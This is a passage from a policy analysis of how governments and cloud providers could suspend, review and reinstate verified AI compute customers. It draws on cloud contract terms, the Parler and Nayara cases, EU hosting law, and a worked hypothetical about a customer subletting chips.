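A data centre already over the threshold when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence for those services, or it may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. If no licence arrives, the operator has to choose between its Chinese customers and its future supply of chips. If it drops the customers, the government has in effect suspended their access without ordering it, so they get no notice from BIS and have no decision to appeal.

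The threshold also appears to apply to all such customers combined. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 600 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another. It could get below the threshold by dropping the smaller customer, even though that customer's chips alone would be well below it. The rule leaves this choice to the operator.

Customers can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. It may be unclear whom they need to persuade, because the press release (BIS, 2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

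Neither of the two House bills on cloud customers, the January 2026 draft and the Cloud Security Act, appears to add a procedure for suspending a customer or giving it a hearing afterwards.

### What cloud contracts allow

For now, the provider usually decides whether to withdraw access, under the terms of its contract with the customer. The constitutional limits on government do not apply to a private company acting on its own behalf.

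In 2025, the standard contracts of the three largest American cloud providers all allowed immediate suspension in some situations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave itself the most freedom.

| | Amazon Web Services | Google Cloud | Microsoft (Online Subscription Agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Security risk, possible liability or fraud, any breach of the agreement, unpaid bills | Breach of the acceptable-use policy, threats to the service, suspected intrusion, legal duty | Breach of terms, unpaid bills, need to prevent unauthorised access to data |
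| Notice | Suspension can take effect as soon as AWS gives notice | 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy, none in urgent cases | Advance notice unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act at once |
| Limits on the suspension | None specified | Ends when the problem is resolved | Only the part of the service necessary, and only while the problem lasts |
| Data | 30 days to retrieve it after an ordinary termination, but no such promise after termination for cause | No promise of access during suspension | Microsoft may delete it if the customer has not fixed the problem after 60 days |

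Google's 24-hour period resembles the second chance in section 558(c), but it is very short. A company could discover a stolen password and lock out the intruder within a day, but it probably could not investigate its own customers that quickly. Google also promised to explain the basis for a suspension if the customer asked, unless the law forbade it.

None of these suspension clauses provided for an appeal to anyone outside the company. A customer could complain to the provider or go to court, but the provider had limited the damages it would pay.

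The data terms would matter a great deal to an AI developer. A company that has spent three months training a model normally stores the partly trained version with the same provider. If it can copy that version out after a suspension, it can resume training elsewhere once it finds enough chips. Otherwise, it could lose all three months of work, even if the provider later admits a mistake.

Large customers can negotiate better terms. A developer that rents tens of thousands of chips for several years is unlikely to accept a standard contract, and it may get a longer notice period or a named executive to call. These negotiated contracts are rarely public, so the standard terms are a better guide to how providers treat small and medium-sized customers than to how they treat large ones.

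### Parler's day of notice

On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account just before midnight the next day. Over the preceding weeks, AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and it had concluded that Parler could not remove such posts reliably. It promised to preserve Parler's data so the company could move it to another host.

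Parler went offline and sued AWS on 11 January, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. The contract did contain a 30-day period, but it also let AWS suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules, and terminate the agreement immediately whenever AWS had the right to suspend.

On 21 January, Barbara Rothstein, a federal judge in Seattle, refused to order AWS to restore service to Parler. Parler had not denied that it was in breach when AWS acted, so its contract claim was likely to fail. It also admitted that money could make up for much of the harm. Seko, the customs broker, too lost its request for an order against CBP on the question of harm.

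Parler returned with a new host in mid-February, after about five weeks offline. It dropped the federal case in March and filed a new one in a Washington state court.

AWS's decision looks less abrupt if the weeks of complaints count as notice, since Parler knew which posts AWS objected to and had time to improve its moderation. But Parler learned the cut-off date only a day and a half ahead, which left very little time to find a new host for a service with millions of users.

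The 30-day notice period gives customers little protection, because almost any breach serious enough to start it would also allow AWS to suspend access immediately. A customer therefore needs to check the contract's exceptions before relying on the notice period.

### Nayara's eight days

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 22 July 2025 because of Nayara's ownership. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of Nayara, and the EU had sanctioned Nayara four days earlier. Neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, which included Nayara's email. Nayara said it had received no warning and could not reach its own data, despite having paid for its licences.

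Nayara announced on 28 July that it had gone to the Delhi High Court over Microsoft's suspension of its services. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, as the case was coming before the judges, so the court never had to decide whether the suspension was lawful. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running.

The court case may have led Microsoft to act sooner, or its lawyers may have finished working out what the sanctions required. Nayara regained access within about eight days, much sooner than Parler returned online. Parler had to set up new hosting for its service, while Microsoft only had to switch Nayara's accounts back on.

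Microsoft had a reason to act first. A company risks a large penalty if it keeps serving a sanctioned customer, but usually only a complaint and perhaps a refund if it cuts off a lawful one by mistake. Microsoft would have borne little of the harm from suspending an innocent firm (*c* in the earlier model). A provider in this position will tend to suspend more readily than a public authority that has to count the harm to both sides.

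A short exchange between Nayara and Microsoft could have prevented much of the damage. Microsoft needed to check which sanctions applied to a service delivered in India, and it could have done so while the email was still working. Nayara did not need to prove anything about its conduct.

### What EU hosting law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives some suspended customers a right to an explanation. It covers *hosting services*, which store information at a customer's request, and its preamble lists cloud computing as one of them.

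Under Article 17, a host that suspends a customer's account or service over content that is illegal or breaks the host's terms must send the customer a statement of reasons by the time the suspension starts. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools in the decision, and the ways to challenge it. Article 14 also requires the host to apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately.

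A statement sent with the suspension explains the decision but gives the customer no chance to change it. AWS's letter to Parler would have met much of a duty to provide such a statement.

The Act gives stronger rights to users of *online platforms*, such as social networks and marketplaces, which spread their users' information to the public. All but the smallest platforms must run a free internal complaints system. Users have at least six months after a decision to complain, and qualified staff, not just software, must decide the outcome. Users can then go to a certified outside dispute body, though its decision does not bind the platform. Ordinary cloud providers do not have to offer either option.

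Article 17 may not help a compute customer much, because it concerns the information that a customer provides. If a provider suspends a French start-up for storing stolen passwords, the start-up should get a statement of reasons. If the provider suspends it because a sanctioned investor has bought a stake, the decision concerns ownership and probably falls outside the article. A suspension over a training run is harder to classify. The article would apply if the provider objected to the data the customer uploaded, but might not if it objected only to the amount of computing used.

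The Act would probably not have helped Nayara, because Microsoft suspended the company over sanctions rather than content, and the Act protects only customers established or located in the EU.

### Verified access to AI models

AI companies have begun to vet some users in advance. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and security researchers who verify their identity through it face fewer automated blocks when they use OpenAI's models for work such as finding software flaws. Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program for similar work in April, and OpenAI has offered special access to vetted life-science organisations. These schemes are the closest existing equivalent to verifying compute customers, although they cover the use of finished models, not the rental of chips.

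OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish a separate procedure for withdrawing verified access, so users have to rely on each company's general terms. Under its terms of use, OpenAI can suspend or close an account for a breach, to comply with the law, or if the use could cause harm. Users who think this was a mistake can appeal to the support team. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes a customer is breaking its rules, and it promises reasonable efforts to give written notice. It has an appeal form for disabled accounts. Neither company's terms set a deadline for deciding an appeal or provide for an outside reviewer.

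A researcher who loses only verified access goes back to the ordinary model and its blocks, which is an inconvenience. Losing the whole account is much worse for a security firm that has built its tools around the model. The general terms allow the model's provider to withdraw either.

Verified users are also easy to suspect wrongly, because their legitimate work resembles an attack. A tester hired to break into a bank's systems may send the model the same requests as a thief. The tester's contract with the bank distinguishes the two, but an automated filter has no access to it. Asking for the contract might take an hour. If the requests look dangerous, the model's provider can block them in the meantime and leave the rest of the account working.

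AI companies also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to a user's conduct. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from regions it does not serve, such as China. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore with a perfect record could lose its access under this policy, much as Samsung's plant lost its VEU status. The only thing it could correct would be its ownership.

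Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses, which is more than TSA publishes about cargo firms. However, the totals combine all kinds of account, so a spammer with fifty fake accounts affects them far more than a verified researcher banned by mistake.

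## Suspending and revoking a verified compute customer

A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, and researchers have proposed for several years that governments use this ability. They have written much less about how a verified customer could contest being cut off.

### What researchers have proposed

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make compute providers check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs. They preferred this to a blanket ban on cloud access for Chinese companies, partly because a provider can shut off remote access at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip. Under their proposal, the government could direct a provider to "pause or cease providing compute" to a customer that broke the rules. Their section on enforcement does not mention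 notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Lennart Heim and other researchers went further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They described milder steps than a full cut-off, such as slowing a customer's access, stopping one job or reducing the computing power available to it. They also wrote that a power to halt training could come with "a process for appeal and corrective action", but left the details open.

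Later work has focused on whether providers can detect and stop a customer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for access that is "traceable, auditable, and revocable". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes account suspension as something providers can already do. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest auditing how much computing cloud companies supply to their customers, but note that such methods detect violations and do not enforce the rules by themselves. No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to specify how long a verified customer has to reply or how soon its appeal must be decided.

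The US government has imposed customer checks without a general scheme. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), it has applied many of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's requirements to particular countries or deals as conditions for access to chips. If this continues, a customer's right to be heard may depend on which data centre it rents from.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that limiting or denying compute to the domestic economy would be "senseless", and that compute controls are unsuitable as a broad system for governing advanced AI at home. This is a strong objection to a scheme that controls which models a customer may train, but a weaker one to a scheme that only checks who the customer is and whether it passes its chips on to others.

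### A procedure built from customs and aviation rules

No government or provider uses the procedure below. Most of its steps come from customs and aviation rules, but how they fit together is inferred from how those rules have worked. The label "new" marks a time limit or safeguard with no direct model. The procedure assumes a law that reserves large compute rentals for verified customers, so a customer who lost that status could no longer rent at that scale.

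| Step | Rule for compute customers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Published criteria sort lapses into minor, serious and urgent | TSA's scale of penalties and GAO's advice to CBP |
| Immediate restriction | Only for urgent lapses, and only on the affected chips, transfers and orders. Ends after 24 hours unless an official confirms it | Urgent AEO suspensions and TSA's emergency amendments. The 24-hour limit is new |
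| Written notice | Specific grounds, the main evidence and how to reply, within 24 hours of any restriction | Examination stations and AEO letters. The 24-hour limit is new |
| Reply | 15 days, or 3 days if the customer is already under restriction | TSA's 15 days. The 3 days are new |
| Decision | Within 3 days of the reply, by an official who took no part in the restriction | Examination-station appeals, moved forward to the first decision. The 3 days are new |
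| Length of suspension | 30 days, renewable only after a fresh review | The EU limit on suspensions for fact-finding. The repeated review is new |
| Appeal | 15 days to file and 15 to decide. Revocation normally waits for the result, but urgent restrictions continue | TSA's deadlines and the stay for examination stations |
| Reinstatement | A repair plan with dates, unannounced checks and an answer within 30 days of the repairs. A one-year wait after revocation | CTPAT's corrective plans, AEO's time for checking repairs and TSA's one-year wait |

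A warning should be enough for a minor lapse, such as reporting a new director two weeks late, but letting another company use the customer's chips without permission is serious. Such a lapse becomes urgent if waiting could cause irreversible harm, such as when an outsider is about to copy a dangerous model out of the data centre. A customer that reports its own lapse should normally get a repair plan instead of a suspension, but the provider should still be able to restrict the affected chips.

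Like TSA's rules for repair stations, the procedure has a faster track for immediate risks, but this track shortens the customer's time to reply instead of removing it. A short timetable also helps the customer, which loses money every day it is restricted, provided it can ask for more time.

Someone other than the official who ordered a restriction should review it, because that official has a reason to defend it. TSA's reviews of repair-station suspensions lack this safeguard, which reduces the staff needed but makes a petition much less useful.

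### One sublet, hour by hour

Suppose a company called Larch, which designs medicines, rents 4,000 chips as a verified customer. It trains a model on 2,000 of them and uses 1,000 to run a service for laboratories. It told the provider that the last 1,000 were for its own experiments, but for six weeks it has been subletting them to Quill, a company nobody has checked.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers look into subletting where relevant and monitor whether use fits the stated purpose. In this case, the provider notices logins from accounts that Larch never listed.

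| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | An automated alert flags the unknown accounts |
| 09:20 | Two employees confirm that the accounts do not belong to Larch's staff or listed contractors |
| 09:30 | The provider blocks Quill's logins and all outgoing transfers from the 1,000 chips. It saves Quill's job, pauses it, and stops accepting new orders from Larch. Larch's other 3,000 chips keep running |
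| 10:00 | The provider phones Larch's emergency contact and informs the agency |
| 15:00 | Larch admits that it rented out idle chips, and sends its contract with Quill |
| Tuesday 09:00 | An agency official confirms the restriction and sends Larch written notice |
| Friday 09:00 | Larch's time to reply ends |
| Day 8 (Monday) | A different official makes the decision |
| Day 23 | Last day to appeal |
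| Day 38 | Last day to decide an appeal filed on day 23 |

If the official suspends Larch on day 8 for 30 days, the suspension ends on day 38. An appeal filed at the last moment would come too late to help, as can happen under CTPAT. But if Larch appeals on day 9, it gets an answer by day 24, with two weeks of the suspension left.

The decision depends largely on who Quill is. If it is a battery start-up that wanted cheap chips, most of the danger is gone. The official could let Larch keep its 3,000 chips, bar it from ordering more for 30 days, and require a list of everyone who can log in. Quill could apply for verification and collect its saved work if it passed.

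Quill might instead belong to a company headquartered in China. In that case, the November 2026 rule on remote access matters if the data centre is outside the United States, because 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips provide about 15.8 million units of total processing performance and the rule's threshold is 12 million. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers changes in use after the original export. Larch's sublet could therefore create a licensing problem for the provider, even though the provider never dealt with Quill.

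The rule applies to a party with "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so the provider's legal risk rises once it learns who owns Quill. The agency should propose revocation if Larch also knew and hid the ownership, but a repair plan may be enough if Quill deceived Larch with false documents.

The restriction could also be a mistake. Suppose the unknown accounts belong to a small firm that Larch bought last month, and the provider overlooked Larch's email about it. Larch forwards the email at 15:00, and the provider lifts the restriction that afternoon. By then, a quarter of Larch's chips have been idle for about six hours. Under TSA's emergency procedure, a cargo firm with equally good evidence could wait 15 days for a decision on its petition.

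### The training run, the saved models and the users

Suppose each chip costs $2 an hour. Blocking all 4,000 until the decision on day 8 would waste about $1.3 million of computing, while blocking only Quill's 1,000 would waste about $340,000. The provider can separate the two groups of chips, so it has little reason to stop Larch's own training run unless it suspects Larch is dangerous too.

If the agency has to stop the run, it should let Larch save its progress first. Training programs regularly store a copy of the partly trained model, called a *checkpoint*. If Larch does this every three hours and the provider cuts the power just before the next save, Larch loses 6,000 chip-hours of work, worth $12,000. A few minutes' delay would avoid that loss. The checkpoint should go into storage where neither Larch nor Quill can copy it during the case.

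The provider should also keep Quill's model until the last appeal is over, because deleting it could destroy evidence or six weeks of legitimate work. But the provider should not be able to open the model without a legal order, especially if the provider builds competing models. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes *confidential computing*, in which hardware hides a customer's code and data from the provider. This could let a provider hold a model that it cannot read, although the agency might need Quill's help to find out what the model does.

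Larch needs its contracts and login records to write a reply, so it should be able to download ordinary files throughout. Even after revocation, a verified customer should get 30 days to collect everything the agency has not frozen.

Suspending the whole account would cut off Larch's laboratories, which have done nothing wrong. Something similar happened on 19 May 2026, when Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's monitoring detected the failure at 22:10 UTC, and the company regained access to its account at 22:29. But its storage, machines and network all needed separate repairs, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

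Programs that Railway ran on other clouds also became unreachable, because the system directing traffic to them was on Google Cloud. Railway had more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). Google had not contacted Railway first, because the suspension was part of an automated action across many accounts. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had issued no public statement explaining the suspension.

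Google corrected its mistake within about 20 minutes, much faster than any appeal could have, but Railway's service was still disrupted for a night. A person should therefore check the evidence before a provider cuts off a customer that has many users of its own. The provider should also have to help restart the service, not just unlock the account.

If the agency revokes Larch's status, the laboratories will need time to move. Customs rules protect goods already in the system when a firm loses its status. The provider could similarly keep Larch's service running for 30 days but not let Larch start new training.

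### Who should decide

The provider can act fastest because it sees the logins and controls the chips, but its interests may not match the public's. At $2 an hour, Larch pays about $70 million a year, so the provider might prefer to believe Larch's excuses. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a provider and an AI developer with close financial ties, such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. The same ties could make a provider too harsh if suspending one customer would help a rival in which the provider had invested.

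Legal penalties can also lead a provider to suspend customers too readily, as Microsoft's suspension of Nayara suggests. If that happened to Larch, it would have only the weak remedies in its contract.

An agency has no revenue at stake, can combine intelligence with reports from several providers, and must answer to the courts. But it may be slow. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. An agency can also abuse its power. Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for public criticism.

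The agency would probably need a new law as well. BIS concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position, but it works through chip licences and creates no general power to order a provider to suspend a customer.

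It would probably be best to let the provider act immediately but require an agency's approval to continue. The provider would restrict Quill's chips at 09:30 on Monday, and the restriction would end at 09:30 on Tuesday unless the agency confirmed it. Without a deadline, the restriction could last indefinitely, like an AEO suspension over suspected smuggling. But an overworked official might miss the deadline and let a dangerous job restart, so an agency should not run such a scheme unless it can keep an official on duty overnight.

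The law could protect the provider from liability if it acted on reasonable evidence and stayed within the 24 hours, or if it followed a written order. The provider should not be able to charge for blocked chips if the customer turns out to have done nothing wrong. In the case of the overlooked email, the provider would lose about $12,000, a small amount that still gives it a reason to read Larch's emails.

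The agency itself should notify Larch and hear its response. Larch would achieve little by arguing with a provider that was only following orders, just as a trader would achieve little by arguing with an EU member state that the Commission had told to suspend it. The agency should also put its orders to the provider in writing. If an official just phoned the provider and suggested dropping Larch, the agency could later deny that it had made a decision.

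For minor lapses, the provider could issue warnings and agree repairs without involving the agency, provided that Larch kept full access to its chips.

### What suspension cannot undo

An aviation authority can have suspect cargo screened again before it flies, but once Quill has copied a model out of the data centre, nobody can get it back. At 10 gigabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes. If the provider gave 15 days' notice before blocking anything, Quill could remove its work and delete the records.

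Blocking outgoing transfers should therefore come first. A block of a few hours disrupts an honest customer little, because a training run does not usually need to send the model anywhere. In the threshold model, a restriction that disrupts an innocent customer little and prevents great harm is worth imposing on slight suspicion. Stopping the computing is more disruptive and needs better evidence.

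If Quill has already copied its model, the provider can only prevent further training. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, 60,000 H100 chips would take around 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the Biden administration's revoked order on AI. At that rate, the roughly one million chip-hours Quill used in its six weeks come to a little under 1 percent of the threshold. This is only partly reassuring, because Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptionally large amounts of compute.

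The provider also has trouble finding out what Quill did. It can measure how much computing a customer used and can probably recognise large training runs, but it cannot check the details without seeing the code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites research in which software identified types of AI job with 95 percent accuracy, and warns that a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice. If honest customers ran 400 large jobs in a month, the software would mislabel 20 of them at that rate. Such an alert is therefore a poor reason to suspend a customer, though the provider would have good reason to ask about the job.

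Notifying Quill reveals much less once the provider has blocked the transfers, because Quill will see at 09:30 that its job has stopped. Investigators might still want to delay notice, perhaps to see who else logs in. The provider could then let the job run while secretly limiting outgoing transfers. An official outside the investigation should approve this for a fixed number of days, based on evidence about this particular customer, which is close to what the court required of the Pentagon in *Hesai*.

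### Coming back through another provider

Quill loses its 1,000 chips on Monday, but by Friday it might rent 250 from each of four other providers. Egan and Heim compare this to *structuring* in banking, where customers split up transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that splitting is hard for the developers of the largest models, who might need more than ten providers to stay below a well-chosen threshold. A customer as small as Quill wouldn't face that difficulty. The paper also recommends measuring both how fast a customer uses computing and how much it uses in total, because a developer could train part of a model with one provider and continue with another.

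The owners of a suspended customer could also start a new company. Egan and Heim's proposed checks would identify people who own at least 25 percent of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. A compute scheme could ask these people whether they had owned or run a customer that lost its status, much as TSA asks the owners of new freight forwarders. It could then use their answers to decide how closely to check the new company.

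Resellers are harder to monitor. Under the simplest rule, a verified customer could not sublet without permission, and an approved reseller would have to verify its own clients. The reseller would also have to cut off a suspended client within 24 hours of an official notice or risk losing its own status.

Authorities should not rely on a reseller's paperwork alone. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used non-working copies of servers with fake serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

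None of this works against a customer that buys its own chips or moves to a country with looser rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the main limitation of controlling access through providers. A customs authority has an easier task, because a trader that wants to sell goods in the EU has to bring them across the EU's border, whereas Quill can train its model almost anywhere and download the result.

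### Shared suspension lists

A second provider can refuse a suspended customer only if it knows about the suspension. The agency could keep a list showing each customer's registered name, its status, the date and the next review. The list should distinguish a customer that asked for a pause from one under investigation or one that lost its status. CTPAT's online system did not make this distinction.

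Larch would appear on Tuesday as "restricted, no new orders". Quill never had verified status, so it would not appear as suspended. Providers would refuse to rent it large numbers of chips until it passed the checks, as they would any unverified company.

Sharing suspensions too quickly would spread mistakes. After the Railway outage, one of Railway's customers made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, according to InfoQ. If every automated suspension had gone straight onto a shared list, Railway and the other accounts affected by Google's action might have been unable to move to another provider. The agency should therefore list a customer only after an official has confirmed the restriction, and correct errors within 24 hours.

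In the United States, customers placed on such a list would probably have a right to a hearing even if the law creating the list did not mention one. As in *Hesai*, listing would damage a customer's reputation and automatically exclude the customer, in this case from large compute rentals everywhere.

Most entries would concern companies, which have less protection than individuals under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. But checking a company means collecting its owners' home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers. Providers do not need to exchange these details, because the agency could keep them and tell a provider only whether an applicant matched an entry. Egan and Heim also suggest *private set intersection*, a technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

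American checks on cloud customers could still raise concerns abroad about privacy and the reach of US law, as Lawfare warned in 2024. If an American list led a French provider to drop a French customer, the customer would reasonably expect to appeal in France. Under the US-EU agreement on trusted traders, each side tells the other about its suspensions but decides for itself whether to act on the other's. A similar arrangement could be a compromise for cloud customers.

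Competition law is another obstacle because cloud companies are rivals. If they told each other how many chips Larch rents, they could guess Larch's plans and adjust their prices. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what providers may share. They are somewhat encouraged by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

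A list of customers to refuse carries more legal risk than a warning about malicious software, because competitors that agree to refuse a customer may be running an illegal boycott. An agency-run list would reduce that risk, because providers would be following a public decision and would see only the customer's status. It would also prevent a provider that builds its own AI models from listing a rival on its own.
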